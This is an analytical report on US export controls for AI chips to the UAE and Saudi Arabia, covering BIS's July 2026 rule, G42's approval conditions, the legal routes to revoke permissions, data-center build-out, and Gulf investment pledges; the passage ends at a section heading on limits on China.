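Helberg called the common operating picture voluntary. If so, G42 could presumably stop providing the data without breaking American law, whereas it could be penalized for breaching a licence condition. It is also hard to judge how well the system works, because the public descriptions come from the Emirati government and an American official who favors the exports.

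### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing for the most important Emirati buyers with a standing permission. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's status as a US "Major Defense Partner" and its help in the war with Iran. The Federal Register made the full text of the permission, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, available for public inspection the same day and formally published it on 14 July.

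American export rules sort countries into groups that determine which goods they can receive without a licence. The UAE had been in groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it from both and added it to A:5, a favored group that includes many NATO allies. Exporters can usually send some military and dual-use goods to A:5 countries under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which replaces the licence application with certifications and record-keeping.

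The move to A:5 alone would have ended chip licensing for the whole country. BIS enforces the chip license requirement only for countries that are in certain D groups and not in A:5 or a similar group, A:6, and for companies with headquarters or parents in China and a few other places. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, except for recipients on a new approved-entity list.

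| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence? | STA for other goods? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
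| All others, including unlisted state-owned companies and government contractors | No | No | Not applicable |

A shipment qualifies only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that listing the purchaser is not enough. For example, G42 could not use its status to obtain servers for an unlisted Emirati bank. But a listed recipient can receive any number of chips.

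Other companies can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS must answer the applicant within another five days and, if the company is approved, start adding it to the list. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, have no stated role. The promise of favorable review for MGX is weaker than it looks because it is in the explanatory preamble, not in the regulation itself. Every shipment to MGX still needs its own approval, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

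Observers disagree about how much the rule changed. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* says press reports that the rule made advanced computing hardware licence-free for the UAE are wrong, because BIS must approve each recipient by name. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. These accounts are compatible, because an ordinary Emirati company still needs a licence for advanced chips, while G42, the company that worried Washington most, no longer does. BIS treated the rule as minor, classifying it as "not significant" for regulatory review and estimating that it would mean about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork.

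Some limits still apply to G42. BIS wrote that being on the list does not override its separate controls on dangerous end uses and end users. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that a supplier still needs a licence to send chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever that company operates. A supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that the chips will train models for a Chinese company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

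These controls leave a gap for ordinary remote use. BIS does not generally treat renting out computing time as an export, so it had limited Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers through licence conditions. Just Security argues that the July rule removed those limits along with the licences. This is probably right even for chips that G42 received earlier, because the export regulations generally release exporters and recipients from a licence's conditions once the goods no longer need a licence. If so, the main remaining checks on a Chinese firm renting G42's chips for commercial work are G42's own commitments, such as its assurance agreement with Microsoft and the common operating picture.

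### Does G42 have to become an American company?

The preamble and the regulation state this condition differently. In the preamble, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for approval to stay on the list. The note in the regulation provides only that their status expires on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and does not mention American ownership. BIS could therefore extend G42's approval even if the company is still Emirati. It could also let the approval lapse by issuing no notice even if G42 has become American, although that would contradict the preamble.

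Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define "U.S. companies" either. For the eight American firms, BIS used a different term, "U.S.-headquartered". On the loosest reading, G42 could satisfy the condition by registering a new parent company in Delaware, with the same owners and the same managers in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati side seems to expect more than that, since Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security.

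The conversion had not gone far by September 2026. G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that month, cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. It already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and Silver Lake, but they do not control it. Core42 also has a small American business, including 20 megawatts of rented capacity in a Minneapolis data center, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), but renting space there would not make it an American company under any obvious definition.

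A sale would be difficult for both governments because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the company is central to the country's AI plans. American ownership would probably free G42 from its expiry date, but it would not entitle the company to chips. The eight American companies receive chips in the UAE under the same list as G42, and BIS can remove them from it too. TNW therefore overstates the benefit when it argues that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right". However, American shareholders would then bear much of the loss from a later cutoff, and they could lobby against one in Washington.

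### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia has received nothing comparable. It remains in group D:4, so suppliers need a licence for every advanced chip they send to Humain, and the conditions of the November 2025 authorization still apply. In August 2026, Just Security expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek terms like the UAE's and doubted that Washington could favor the UAE over them for long. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template for other Gulf states.

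A later US government could slow supply to Humain without an announcement, by no longer issuing licences. To slow supply to the listed recipients in the UAE, it would have to change or suspend a published rule, or wait for G42's approval to expire.

### Ways to end a permission

A licence is the easiest permission to end. Under the export regulations, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and it doesn't have to show that anyone broke a condition. It can also stop a shipment that has already left and order the carrier to return the goods or unload them at the next port.

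BIS would remove a company from the approved-entity list by publishing an amendment. The July rule includes a procedure for joining the list but none for removal, so it gives a listed company no right to a warning or a hearing. BIS could also restrict a company without removing it, because end-use and end-user controls still apply to everyone on the list. For example, it could add the company to its Entity List of foreign parties, and suppliers would then need a licence to send it controlled goods. Where BIS sees a risk of a prohibited end use, it can also require a licence by writing privately to the suppliers.

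Because expiry requires no action, G42's approval will end if officials disagree about renewing it in the spring of 2027 or don't get round to deciding. This gives officials who oppose the exports an advantage they did not have in July 2026, when supporters had already persuaded BIS to act.

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement is still in the regulations, as Covington explains. A later administration that wanted to restrict chips everywhere could start enforcing it, although it would also have to deal with the exception for listed recipients in the UAE.

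Repealing the Diffusion Rule could also weaken US control over chip exports to the UAE. For the most powerful chips, the UAE's remaining licence requirement rests on the rule's worldwide provision, because the July rule rewrote only the provision for less powerful ones. If BIS now repealed the Diffusion Rule and restored the old wording, the UAE's place in A:5 would exempt every recipient in the country from that requirement, listed or not, unless BIS added new language to prevent this.

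### Could a court stop a reversal?

A later administration could probably reverse the July rule without the usual rulemaking process. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final rule takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's powers, exempts export controls from these steps. The exemption, which BIS used in July, covers tightening controls as well as loosening them. The Act does require advance notice to two congressional committees.

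The 2018 Act also prevents companies from challenging export controls in the usual way, which is to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. A company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the statute, but these arguments are hard to win. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel made the second argument after BIS put it on the Entity List, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing.

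As a foreign company operating abroad, G42 could claim few constitutional rights. It could claim more if it became an American company, and Microsoft or Oracle could already bring a constitutional claim. But the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so even an American company would need a stronger complaint than lost sales or idle buildings. It might have one if, for example, it could show that the government had cut it off to punish its political speech. That argument would be much harder to make against a slowdown that applied to every company.

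### One shipment under three sets of rules

Suppose that G42 orders 5,000 GB300s for its own cluster in Abu Dhabi, enough to draw about 10 megawatts.

A supplier shipping servers to G42 in spring 2026 needs a licence. The shipment counts towards G42's ceiling of 35,000 chips, and G42 has to meet the security and reporting conditions. If US officials have concerns, they can delay the application or suspend the licence before the servers leave.

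In autumn 2026, the supplier checks that G42 and every end user are on the list. It looks for signs that the chips are meant for a Chinese company or a prohibited use, then files the routine export declaration and ships them. BIS makes no decision about the order, and would make none if it were for 50,000 chips.

If BIS does not extend G42's approval, the supplier will need a licence again from May 2027. The supplier needs permission at the time of export, even if G42 signed the contract and paid while the approval was in force. The July rule makes no exception for chips already in transit when the approval expires, though BIS often makes one when it tightens a rule. The supplier might be able to use an older licence if it has not expired and covers enough chips. Otherwise it would have to apply for a new one, and BIS could attach new conditions.

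The lapse would not necessarily stop the whole campus. OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate Stargate UAE, have approvals with no end date. If one of them received the chips and only listed companies used them, the supplier would apparently need no licence. That could depend on whether BIS counted G42, which is building the cluster, as an end user. A government that wanted to stop chips from reaching the site would therefore have to act against American companies as well.

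### Chips already in the Gulf

Withdrawing permission would not shut down a data center that already has its chips. Delivered chips remain under American export rules, so G42 would still have to comply with those rules to move the chips to another country or transfer them to another owner. BIS could also restrict exports of spare parts, software and technical help, which would make a cluster harder to maintain over time. But BIS has no power to seize hardware in Abu Dhabi and would need the Emirati government's help to recover it. The common operating picture is meant to show American officials how G42 uses its chips, but no public description of it mentions a way to turn the chips off remotely.

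The US government has more influence over chips run by American companies, since Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI must obey US law wherever they operate. It could order them to stop certain work in the UAE, but would need legal authority beyond the export permission. For clusters that G42 or Humain owns and runs, cutting off exports would mainly prevent expansion. AI chips typically stay in service for about five years, so those installed by the time G42's approval expires could still be training and running models in the early 2030s.

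## How much has been delivered, and how did the Gulf react to delays and threats?

By early December 2026, G42 had finished the buildings for the first 200 megawatts (MW) of the UAE-US AI campus, or 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts (GW). Advanced chips had reached the UAE, but nobody had publicly confirmed that any were running at the campus. In Saudi Arabia, Humain had orders, financing and customers, but much of the capacity involved will not open before late 2027.

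The first chips arrived about a year after the May 2025 announcement, and in November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. Neither Gulf government seems to have publicly accused the United States of breaking its word over the delay or the threat. Their restraint is weaker evidence of how they react to delays and threats than it looks, because the campus had no finished buildings for the chips during the wait, and the tax has not gone beyond a remark.

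| Project | Promise or plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI campus | 5 GW, with no completion date | Buildings for 200 MW complete |
| Stargate UAE, the first cluster on the campus | 200 MW by the end of 2026, 1 GW by about October 2028 | 200 MW entering commissioning, next phase in preparation |
| Chips for the UAE | A reported 500,000 a year from 2025 | First batch arrived by May 2026, quantity unpublished |
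| Humain and Nvidia | 500 MW, starting with 18,000 chips | Deal expanded by up to 84 MW in October 2026 |
| Humain and Amazon | An "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion | Up to 50 MW planned by 2028 |
| Humain's campus at Neom | 360 MW in phases from late 2027 | Under construction, with a preliminary deal for up to 50 MW |

### The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi

The US Department of Commerce announced that builders were breaking ground on a 1 GW data center when the two presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The first 200 MW were due by the end of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

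That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executive of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, gave an earlier date for the first phase, the third quarter of 2026. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) quotes him as saying that the 200 MW would be "in place and ready" by then, and reports that more than 5,000 people were working on the site. By June 2026 the date had slipped to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The war with Iran, which began in February, may explain the delay. In September Khazna, the G42 company building the site, was still aiming for the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg report published in Arabic by Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

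On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete. The data center was not yet open. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* summarizes Khazna's announcement that construction had finished and the facility was "now entering its commissioning phase", in which engineers test the power, cooling and network equipment under load before customers rely on it. The builders had therefore missed Al Mubarak's date and had a few weeks left to meet the original one.

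The location of the chips is less clear. According to the UAE Embassy, the ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May 2026. He spoke of chips delivered "to the UAE" but did not give a number, a buyer or a site. The campus buildings did not begin commissioning until about seven months later, so those chips presumably went to other data centers or into storage.

*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, put the compute running at the site on 18 November at zero. Epoch AI inferred this from the construction schedule and company disclosures because its latest satellite image was a year old by then, but the estimate fits Khazna's own account. Some chips may already be in the racks, but the cluster was probably not yet serving customers in early December.

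The embassy also gives a much larger figure, with "the first 500-megawatts coming online" in 2026. This is almost certainly wrong for the campus. Al Mubarak, G42 and Khazna all gave 200 MW, and so did Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* (2026), published the same month as the ambassador's statement. Adding the 100 MW data center that Khazna was about to deliver in Ajman, another emirate, brings the total only to 300 MW. The embassy may have included a later phase that was still only planned.

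OpenAI's role as tenant is also in some doubt. The company has cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the name from newer projects. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the UAE campus has also stopped using "Stargate" for its first phase. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was still making good progress in the UAE and declined to say more. Epoch AI continues to list OpenAI as the user of the chips and G42 as their likely owner. Dropping the name does not necessarily mean that the tenant has changed. If OpenAI did take less space than planned, that would be the company's decision rather than the US government's.

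Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. It is based on eight more 100 MW buildings, with construction starts staggered over several months from December 2025 and about a year and a half for each building. But in December 2026, Khazna was only mobilizing for the next phase, which normally means bringing contractors and equipment to the site. If construction of the eight buildings starts in early 2027 and goes at the same pace, they will be ready in the second half of 2028. That is later than Epoch AI's estimate but close to what G42 said in October 2025.

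The remaining 4 GW have no public schedule. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). So even with unlimited chips, the UAE would need years to build the power supply.

### How far 35,000 chips go

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated in May 2025 that a 5 GW campus would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, a slightly older Blackwell model than the GB300. Combs quotes the estimate in *UAE chip deal*. That is two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

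At that rate, the 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in November 2025 would draw 70 MW. The table compares this authorization with the plans for the UAE.

| Compared with | Chips needed or allowed | Share that 35,000 chips cover |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of the campus | 100,000 | 35% |
| Full 1 GW cluster | 500,000 | 7% |
| Full 5 GW campus | 2.5 million | 1.4% |
| G42's reported share of the annual imports | 100,000 a year | 35%, or about four months |
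| The UAE's reported annual total | 500,000 a year | 7%, or about 26 days |

G42 would therefore have needed almost three such authorizations to fill the first two buildings on its own. Epoch AI projects that those buildings will hold computing power equal to 253,000 H100s, which supports the figure of 100,000 chips. A GB300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100 at the same precision, so 253,000 H100s are equivalent to roughly 100,000 GB300s.

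The result depends on a few assumptions, but the authorization would not fill the two buildings under any of them. It would cover 26 percent of the first phase if each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, and 44 percent if each needed 2.5 kilowatts. The share would also be smaller if the 200 MW refers only to computing equipment, as Epoch AI assumes, because cooling would then use additional power and more chips would fit. The largest uncertainty is the meaning of "GB300", which Nvidia also uses for a module that carries two graphics processors. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, 35,000 of them would draw about 140 MW and cover 70 percent of the first phase.

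G42 was also not the only possible supplier of chips to the site. American companies could apply to bring their own, and Microsoft had already received a licence for chips equivalent to roughly 7,500 GB300s for its data centers elsewhere in the country. Together, the two announced approvals allowed about 42,500 chips, or 8.5 percent of one year's imports under the reported draft. That total is a fair measure of what Washington had publicly approved by the spring of 2026, but it no longer limits supply, because the July 2026 rule set no ceiling for the recipients on its list.

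Counting chips will also become less useful as chips improve. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will provide computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, eight times the first phase's total on five times the power. If Washington had promised a fixed number of chips a year, that promise would have become more valuable with each new generation. A promise in megawatts would also have gained value, but more slowly.

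### Humain's orders, customers and money

Humain's own authorization for 35,000 chips is still in force and also comes to 70 MW. The company aims to have 3 GW running by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), so the authorization covers a little over 2 percent of that goal. In September 2026, Humain still described plans for more than 6 GW in the kingdom and said the work was on schedule despite the war. The 3 GW goal may be a milestone toward the 6 GW plan.

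On 22 October 2026, Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by up to 84 MW. This includes 50 MW for an undisclosed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The expansion reportedly involves about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. This is 50% more than Heim's figure and suggests that the chips are from a newer generation that uses more power than Blackwell.

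These chips may exceed Humain's ceiling. With the 18,000 GB300s that the company ordered in May 2025, the total would be 45,000, which is 10,000 above the ceiling. The Commerce Department set the ceiling in GB300 equivalents, so the new chips would use it up faster if they are more powerful than GB300s. To exceed it, Humain would need further permission from BIS, unless the American customer obtains its own licence. About 60 percent of the new capacity is for that customer, so a refusal would affect an American company as well as Humain.

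Humain also reportedly has systems from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, in operation already, though it is unclear how many. Its other projects are further off:

- Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October to use up to 50 MW at Humain's planned campus in Neom, on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the site will open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027 and that Humain plans 360 MW there.
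- Amazon said around the start of September that it would provide up to 50 MW by 2028 in its first AI Zone in the kingdom.

The Nvidia expansion and the Nebius and Amazon figures total 184 MW, about 6 percent of the 2030 goal. The true total could be lower because Amazon might be the unnamed American customer and the Nebius agreement is not final.

Humain's recent financing is small by comparison. On 9 November the company signed agreements worth SR2.5 billion ($667 million) with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund to pay for graphics processors, substations and grid connections. They were the first under a January framework that outlined up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of capacity. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that price, the November agreements would pay for about 18 MW, and the whole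 framework for about an eighth of the planned 250 MW.

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, recently took a 49 percent stake in Humain in a transaction that includes SR9.9 billion (about $2.6 billion) for future investments. In September, Humain was also planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Even so, a lack of money may now limit Humain as much as American licensing does. If Humain falls short of 3 GW in 2030, it will be hard to tell how much of the shortfall the US government caused.

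### The wait for the first chips

When the agreement was announced in May 2025, a source familiar with the UAE's plans told Combs that approved Emirati entities "will have access to the chips they need". The Commerce Department authorized G42's first purchases six months later, and the ambassador confirmed a delivery about six months after that. If the reported draft had taken effect as written, the UAE could have imported up to 500,000 chips over those twelve months.

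No official has fully explained the delay in public. Part of it came from unsettled security terms, and Just Security also blamed infighting between agencies. In October 2025, American newspapers reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was holding back approvals until the UAE firmed up its investments in the United States. If the reports were right, each government was waiting for the other to act first. The UAE could have argued that Washington had added a condition, or Washington could have argued that the UAE had not yet met one.

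Emirati officials and executives made neither argument in public. In October 2025, while G42 still had no licence, a company representative said that construction was "progressing steadily towards the planned 2026 delivery". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described "a journey of over two years" in which the company had built up a record to prove itself "a reliable and trusted partner" to American firms. When the first chips arrived, the ambassador announced that more were on the way and did not complain about the timing.

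The UAE was evidently willing to wait a year without calling the delay a breach, but it had good reasons for patience that would not apply to a slowdown. The published framework contains no delivery date, so Washington missed no deadline. The campus was not due to open until late 2026, so it could not have used chips that arrived in 2025, though G42 could have used them in its other data centers. The UAE also wanted licence-free access from the officials who were keeping it waiting, and a public quarrel in the winter of 2025 might have prevented it from winning that access in July 2026.

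Emirati officials have good reason to stay polite as long as they expect the chips to arrive eventually. They would have much less to gain from silence if a later administration stopped the supply for good. They may also have complained strongly in private, as allied governments usually do in such disputes. The public record from 2025 and 2026 does not show whether they thought Washington was breaking its word.

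### Damage from the war with Iran

The war has done more direct harm to Gulf data centers than American policy has. On its first day, the software company Salesforce lost both of its data centers in the UAE, according to *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026). Al-Eqtisadiah reports that in July 2026, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran announced it had fired missiles at them. The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, responded by calling data centers "more important than bridges" and saying his country would stop advertising their locations.

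The reported damage did not include the Abu Dhabi campus. State-backed companies kept building there after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence. It had an interest in saying so, but its actions since then are consistent with the statement. The sector could also still raise money despite the war. In July, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund.

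Foreign companies may be warier than the Gulf governments. Jacopo Piccelli of FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data-center operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred while international ones were divided, with some preferring to wait. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University who also invests in AI, expected the large American cloud companies to spread their computing across more regions as a hedge. He warned that the Gulf's giant projects could end up as high-tech real estate with no servers unless those companies made long-term commitments and American rules became clear.

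Ma's warning suggests that the cause of any later shortfall may be hard to establish. If half of the campus stands empty in 2029, Emirati officials might blame an American slowdown, but Microsoft or OpenAI might have stayed away because of the missiles. Either government could also blame the war for missed dates, whatever the real cause. Emirati officials, for example, might do so to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

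### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On 20 November 2026, at a White House press conference after a trip to Asia, Trump said that his government was "not going to allow" American companies to build data centers in other countries. He immediately softened this, saying that "if they do that, they can", but that they would pay "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump called the proposal "a breaking story" and admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials.

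Trump's stated reason was that otherwise "China will take all of them". He did not explain how, but he may have meant Chinese companies renting computing power in third countries, which is how some of them get around the ban on buying the best American chips. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries to keep the technology from China, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Trump also talked about industry and jobs. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that letting chipmaking move abroad "was very destructive to our country". *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) adds that he wanted the most advanced AI to stay in American hands.

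He presented the tax as a way to beat China to what he calls "super intelligence", so he was not trying to slow AI down. In the same appearance, he urged American towns to accept data centers in exchange for money. Many voters had objected to data centers in the midterm elections weeks earlier. His only example of a foreign project was in Finland, where Google had said in September that it would invest €13 billion. He does not appear to have mentioned the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

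The threat had no visible legal basis. *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) points out that only Congress can impose a federal tax. Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress for one or rely on powers he already had. *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, also found no details. The White House repeated his remarks in a summary of the briefing but published no policy that day. It seems not to have published a proposal or an exemption for the Gulf by early December.

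Trump could also discourage such projects without a vote in Congress, by having BIS withdraw permission for the chips that go into them. Gulf officials therefore had reason to take the remarks seriously, even though the president cannot levy a tax by himself.

Taken literally, Trump's tax would apply to some Gulf projects but not others. Microsoft has its own data centers in the UAE, and Amazon is to operate the AI Zone in Saudi Arabia, so both could owe it. Khazna is an Emirati company, so the buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus would seem exempt, although OpenAI and Oracle might have to pay if the tax also covered the equipment they install or run there. If G42, which is also Emirati, became an American company, as BIS wants, the tax could apply to what it builds in the UAE.

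The threat also conflicts with what the United States agreed to do in May 2025, which was to "facilitate" the launch of the 1 GW data center. Taxing American cloud companies for building in Abu Dhabi would hinder it. The Emirati government could fairly have raised this objection but does not seem to have done so publicly, and there is no sign of a public protest from Riyadh either.

The regional press was divided about what the threat meant for business. Three days after Trump spoke, MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) said the threat added policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. In the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggested that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an advantage. This is plausible if the tax falls only on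 building data centers. American companies need some computing power close to their foreign customers, for speed and because some countries require companies to process data locally. If building their own data centers in the Gulf were taxed, they might rent space from Khazna or Humain instead.

Share prices are little help in judging the reaction because G42, Khazna and Humain are not publicly traded. Khazna's actions are more informative. Less than three weeks after the threat, it announced that it was mobilizing for the next phase of the campus, which suggests it did not expect the tax to drive away its American tenants. However, a company with two finished buildings and a state-backed owner would probably not have changed course over one remark.

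The Gulf governments may have kept quiet because they did not believe the threat, expected an exemption, or saw no point in objecting to a policy that did not yet exist. None of these reasons would apply if BIS published a rule that blocked chip shipments to them. But the president who made the agreements publicly contradicted them without provoking an open dispute, so a later administration could probably discuss a slowdown in public before deciding on one.

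## What have the Gulf states given in return, and what could they withhold?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have together pledged about $2.4 trillion in investment and purchases to the United States, but the best counts of actual deals come to a fraction of that. The UAE has also restricted its main AI company's dealings with China and supported American operations against Iran. If the United States stopped supplying chips, both states could slow their investments, turn to Chinese suppliers, restrict American forces or use oil policy against Washington. Each of these steps would hurt them too, and China could not soon supply chips on the scale they want.

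### Money pledged and money spent

The UAE announced its ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in March 2025, two months before the AI Acceleration Partnership. The White House did not explain how the investments would reach that total, according to Reuters' *UAE announces $1.4 trillion investment plan after meeting with US officials* (2025). It is hard to treat the whole sum as payment for chips, because the pledge preceded the partnership and also covers energy and manufacturing. Japan, South Korea and the European Union made similar pledges that year under threat of tariffs. *The America First investment pledges* (Auclair and Mazarei, 2026) examines how realistic all these commitments are, and the Daily Herald quotes the pair's short answer that "they are clouded with uncertainty."

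In June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Howard Lutnick reviewed a progress report that put the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy did not give the targets or a total. In an October letter, the ambassador put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that he did not show how the projects he listed add up to that.

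The most detailed list comes from a business lobby, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. Its *Delivering on Promises* (2026) counts more than $100 billion of investments, purchases and deals announced in the year after Trump's visit, while meeting the framework would take an average of $140 billion a year. The list also includes large items that few people would call investment in America. Boeing aircraft orders from three Emirati airlines make up $65.5 billion of it, and airlines mostly pay for aircraft on delivery, years later. Another entry is a $60 billion expansion of oil and gas production in the UAE itself. The council does not show which entries it included in its total.

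In its July 2026 rule, BIS put the UAE's existing investment in the United States at $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register. *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Emirati officials repeated the figure in New York in November. The UAE built up most of those holdings over decades, so they show how much it has at stake in America but not whether it is keeping its new pledge.

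Deals by state funds are a stricter measure. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reports that Gulf funds together invested a record $53.9 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States. Abu Dhabi's funds took part in about half the deals. If they also supplied half the money that went to the United States, they invested about $13 billion there in six months, a fifth of the pace the framework needs. The true Emirati figure is higher because this count leaves out purchases and some spending by state companies.

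Saudi Arabia's pledge is harder to believe. The original $600 billion equals about 60 percent of the kingdom's annual output, according to Tim Callen, a former International Monetary Fund official quoted in Fortune (2025). He calculated that the kingdom would have to quintuple the US share of its imports within four years. The Jerusalem Post reported that the crown prince gave no timetable when he raised the pledge to $1 trillion in November 2025, and that Trump asked him the next day to make it $1.5 trillion. Companies signed or "highlighted" about $270 billion of agreements that week. These included Humain's planned purchase of 600,000 Nvidia chips, so part of what Saudi Arabia has offered in return for chips is payment for them.

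American public money may finance some of the Saudi purchases. In July 2026 the US Export-Import Bank and the Public Investment Fund (PIF) agreed on a framework for up to $15 billion in export credit that PIF companies would use to buy American goods, according to Arab News' *PIF signs $15bn financing deal with US EXIM to support strategic projects* (2026).

| Pledge | Face value | Nearest public count |
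|---|---|---|
| UAE investment framework | $1.4 trillion over ten years | More than $100 billion announced in the first year, much of it aircraft orders |
| UAE data centers in America | At least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | None |
| Saudi investment and trade | Almost $1 trillion, no deadline | About $270 billion signed or highlighted in November 2025 |

Saudi holdings in the United States have not grown much. Callen's *The Ties That Bind* found that the kingdom's American shares and bonds stayed at around $335 billion in the year to July 2025, because sales offset rising share prices. Its holdings of US government bonds rose by about $12 billion in the year to June 2026, according to figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s US Treasury holdings rise 1.6% to $142.5bn* (2026). The clearest new investment is PIF's purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts, for $29 billion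 according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets*.

### The matching data centers

The UAE has promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers to match its own, the only financial pledge explicitly linked to the chips. When BIS allowed licence-free supply in July 2026, it noted that the UAE had reaffirmed this commitment. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion. At that rate, matching the full 5 GW would cost $190 billion, or about 14 percent of the $1.4 trillion.

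Whether the UAE is keeping up with its matching investments in the US depends on how they are counted. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX joined the consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American builder, for about $40 billion, and Mubadala co-led a $1.4 billion funding round for another, Crusoe. If a minority stake counts as a match for the whole site, the UAE has probably matched its first phase several times over. If the UAE must pay for an equal number of megawatts itself, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it has done so. After a cutoff, either government would have trouble proving whether the UAE had invested the full amount.

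These payments are also unusual because the payer keeps what it buys. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and will profit if the companies do well. It would still own those shares after a cutoff, though a slowdown could reduce their value.

### Limits on China

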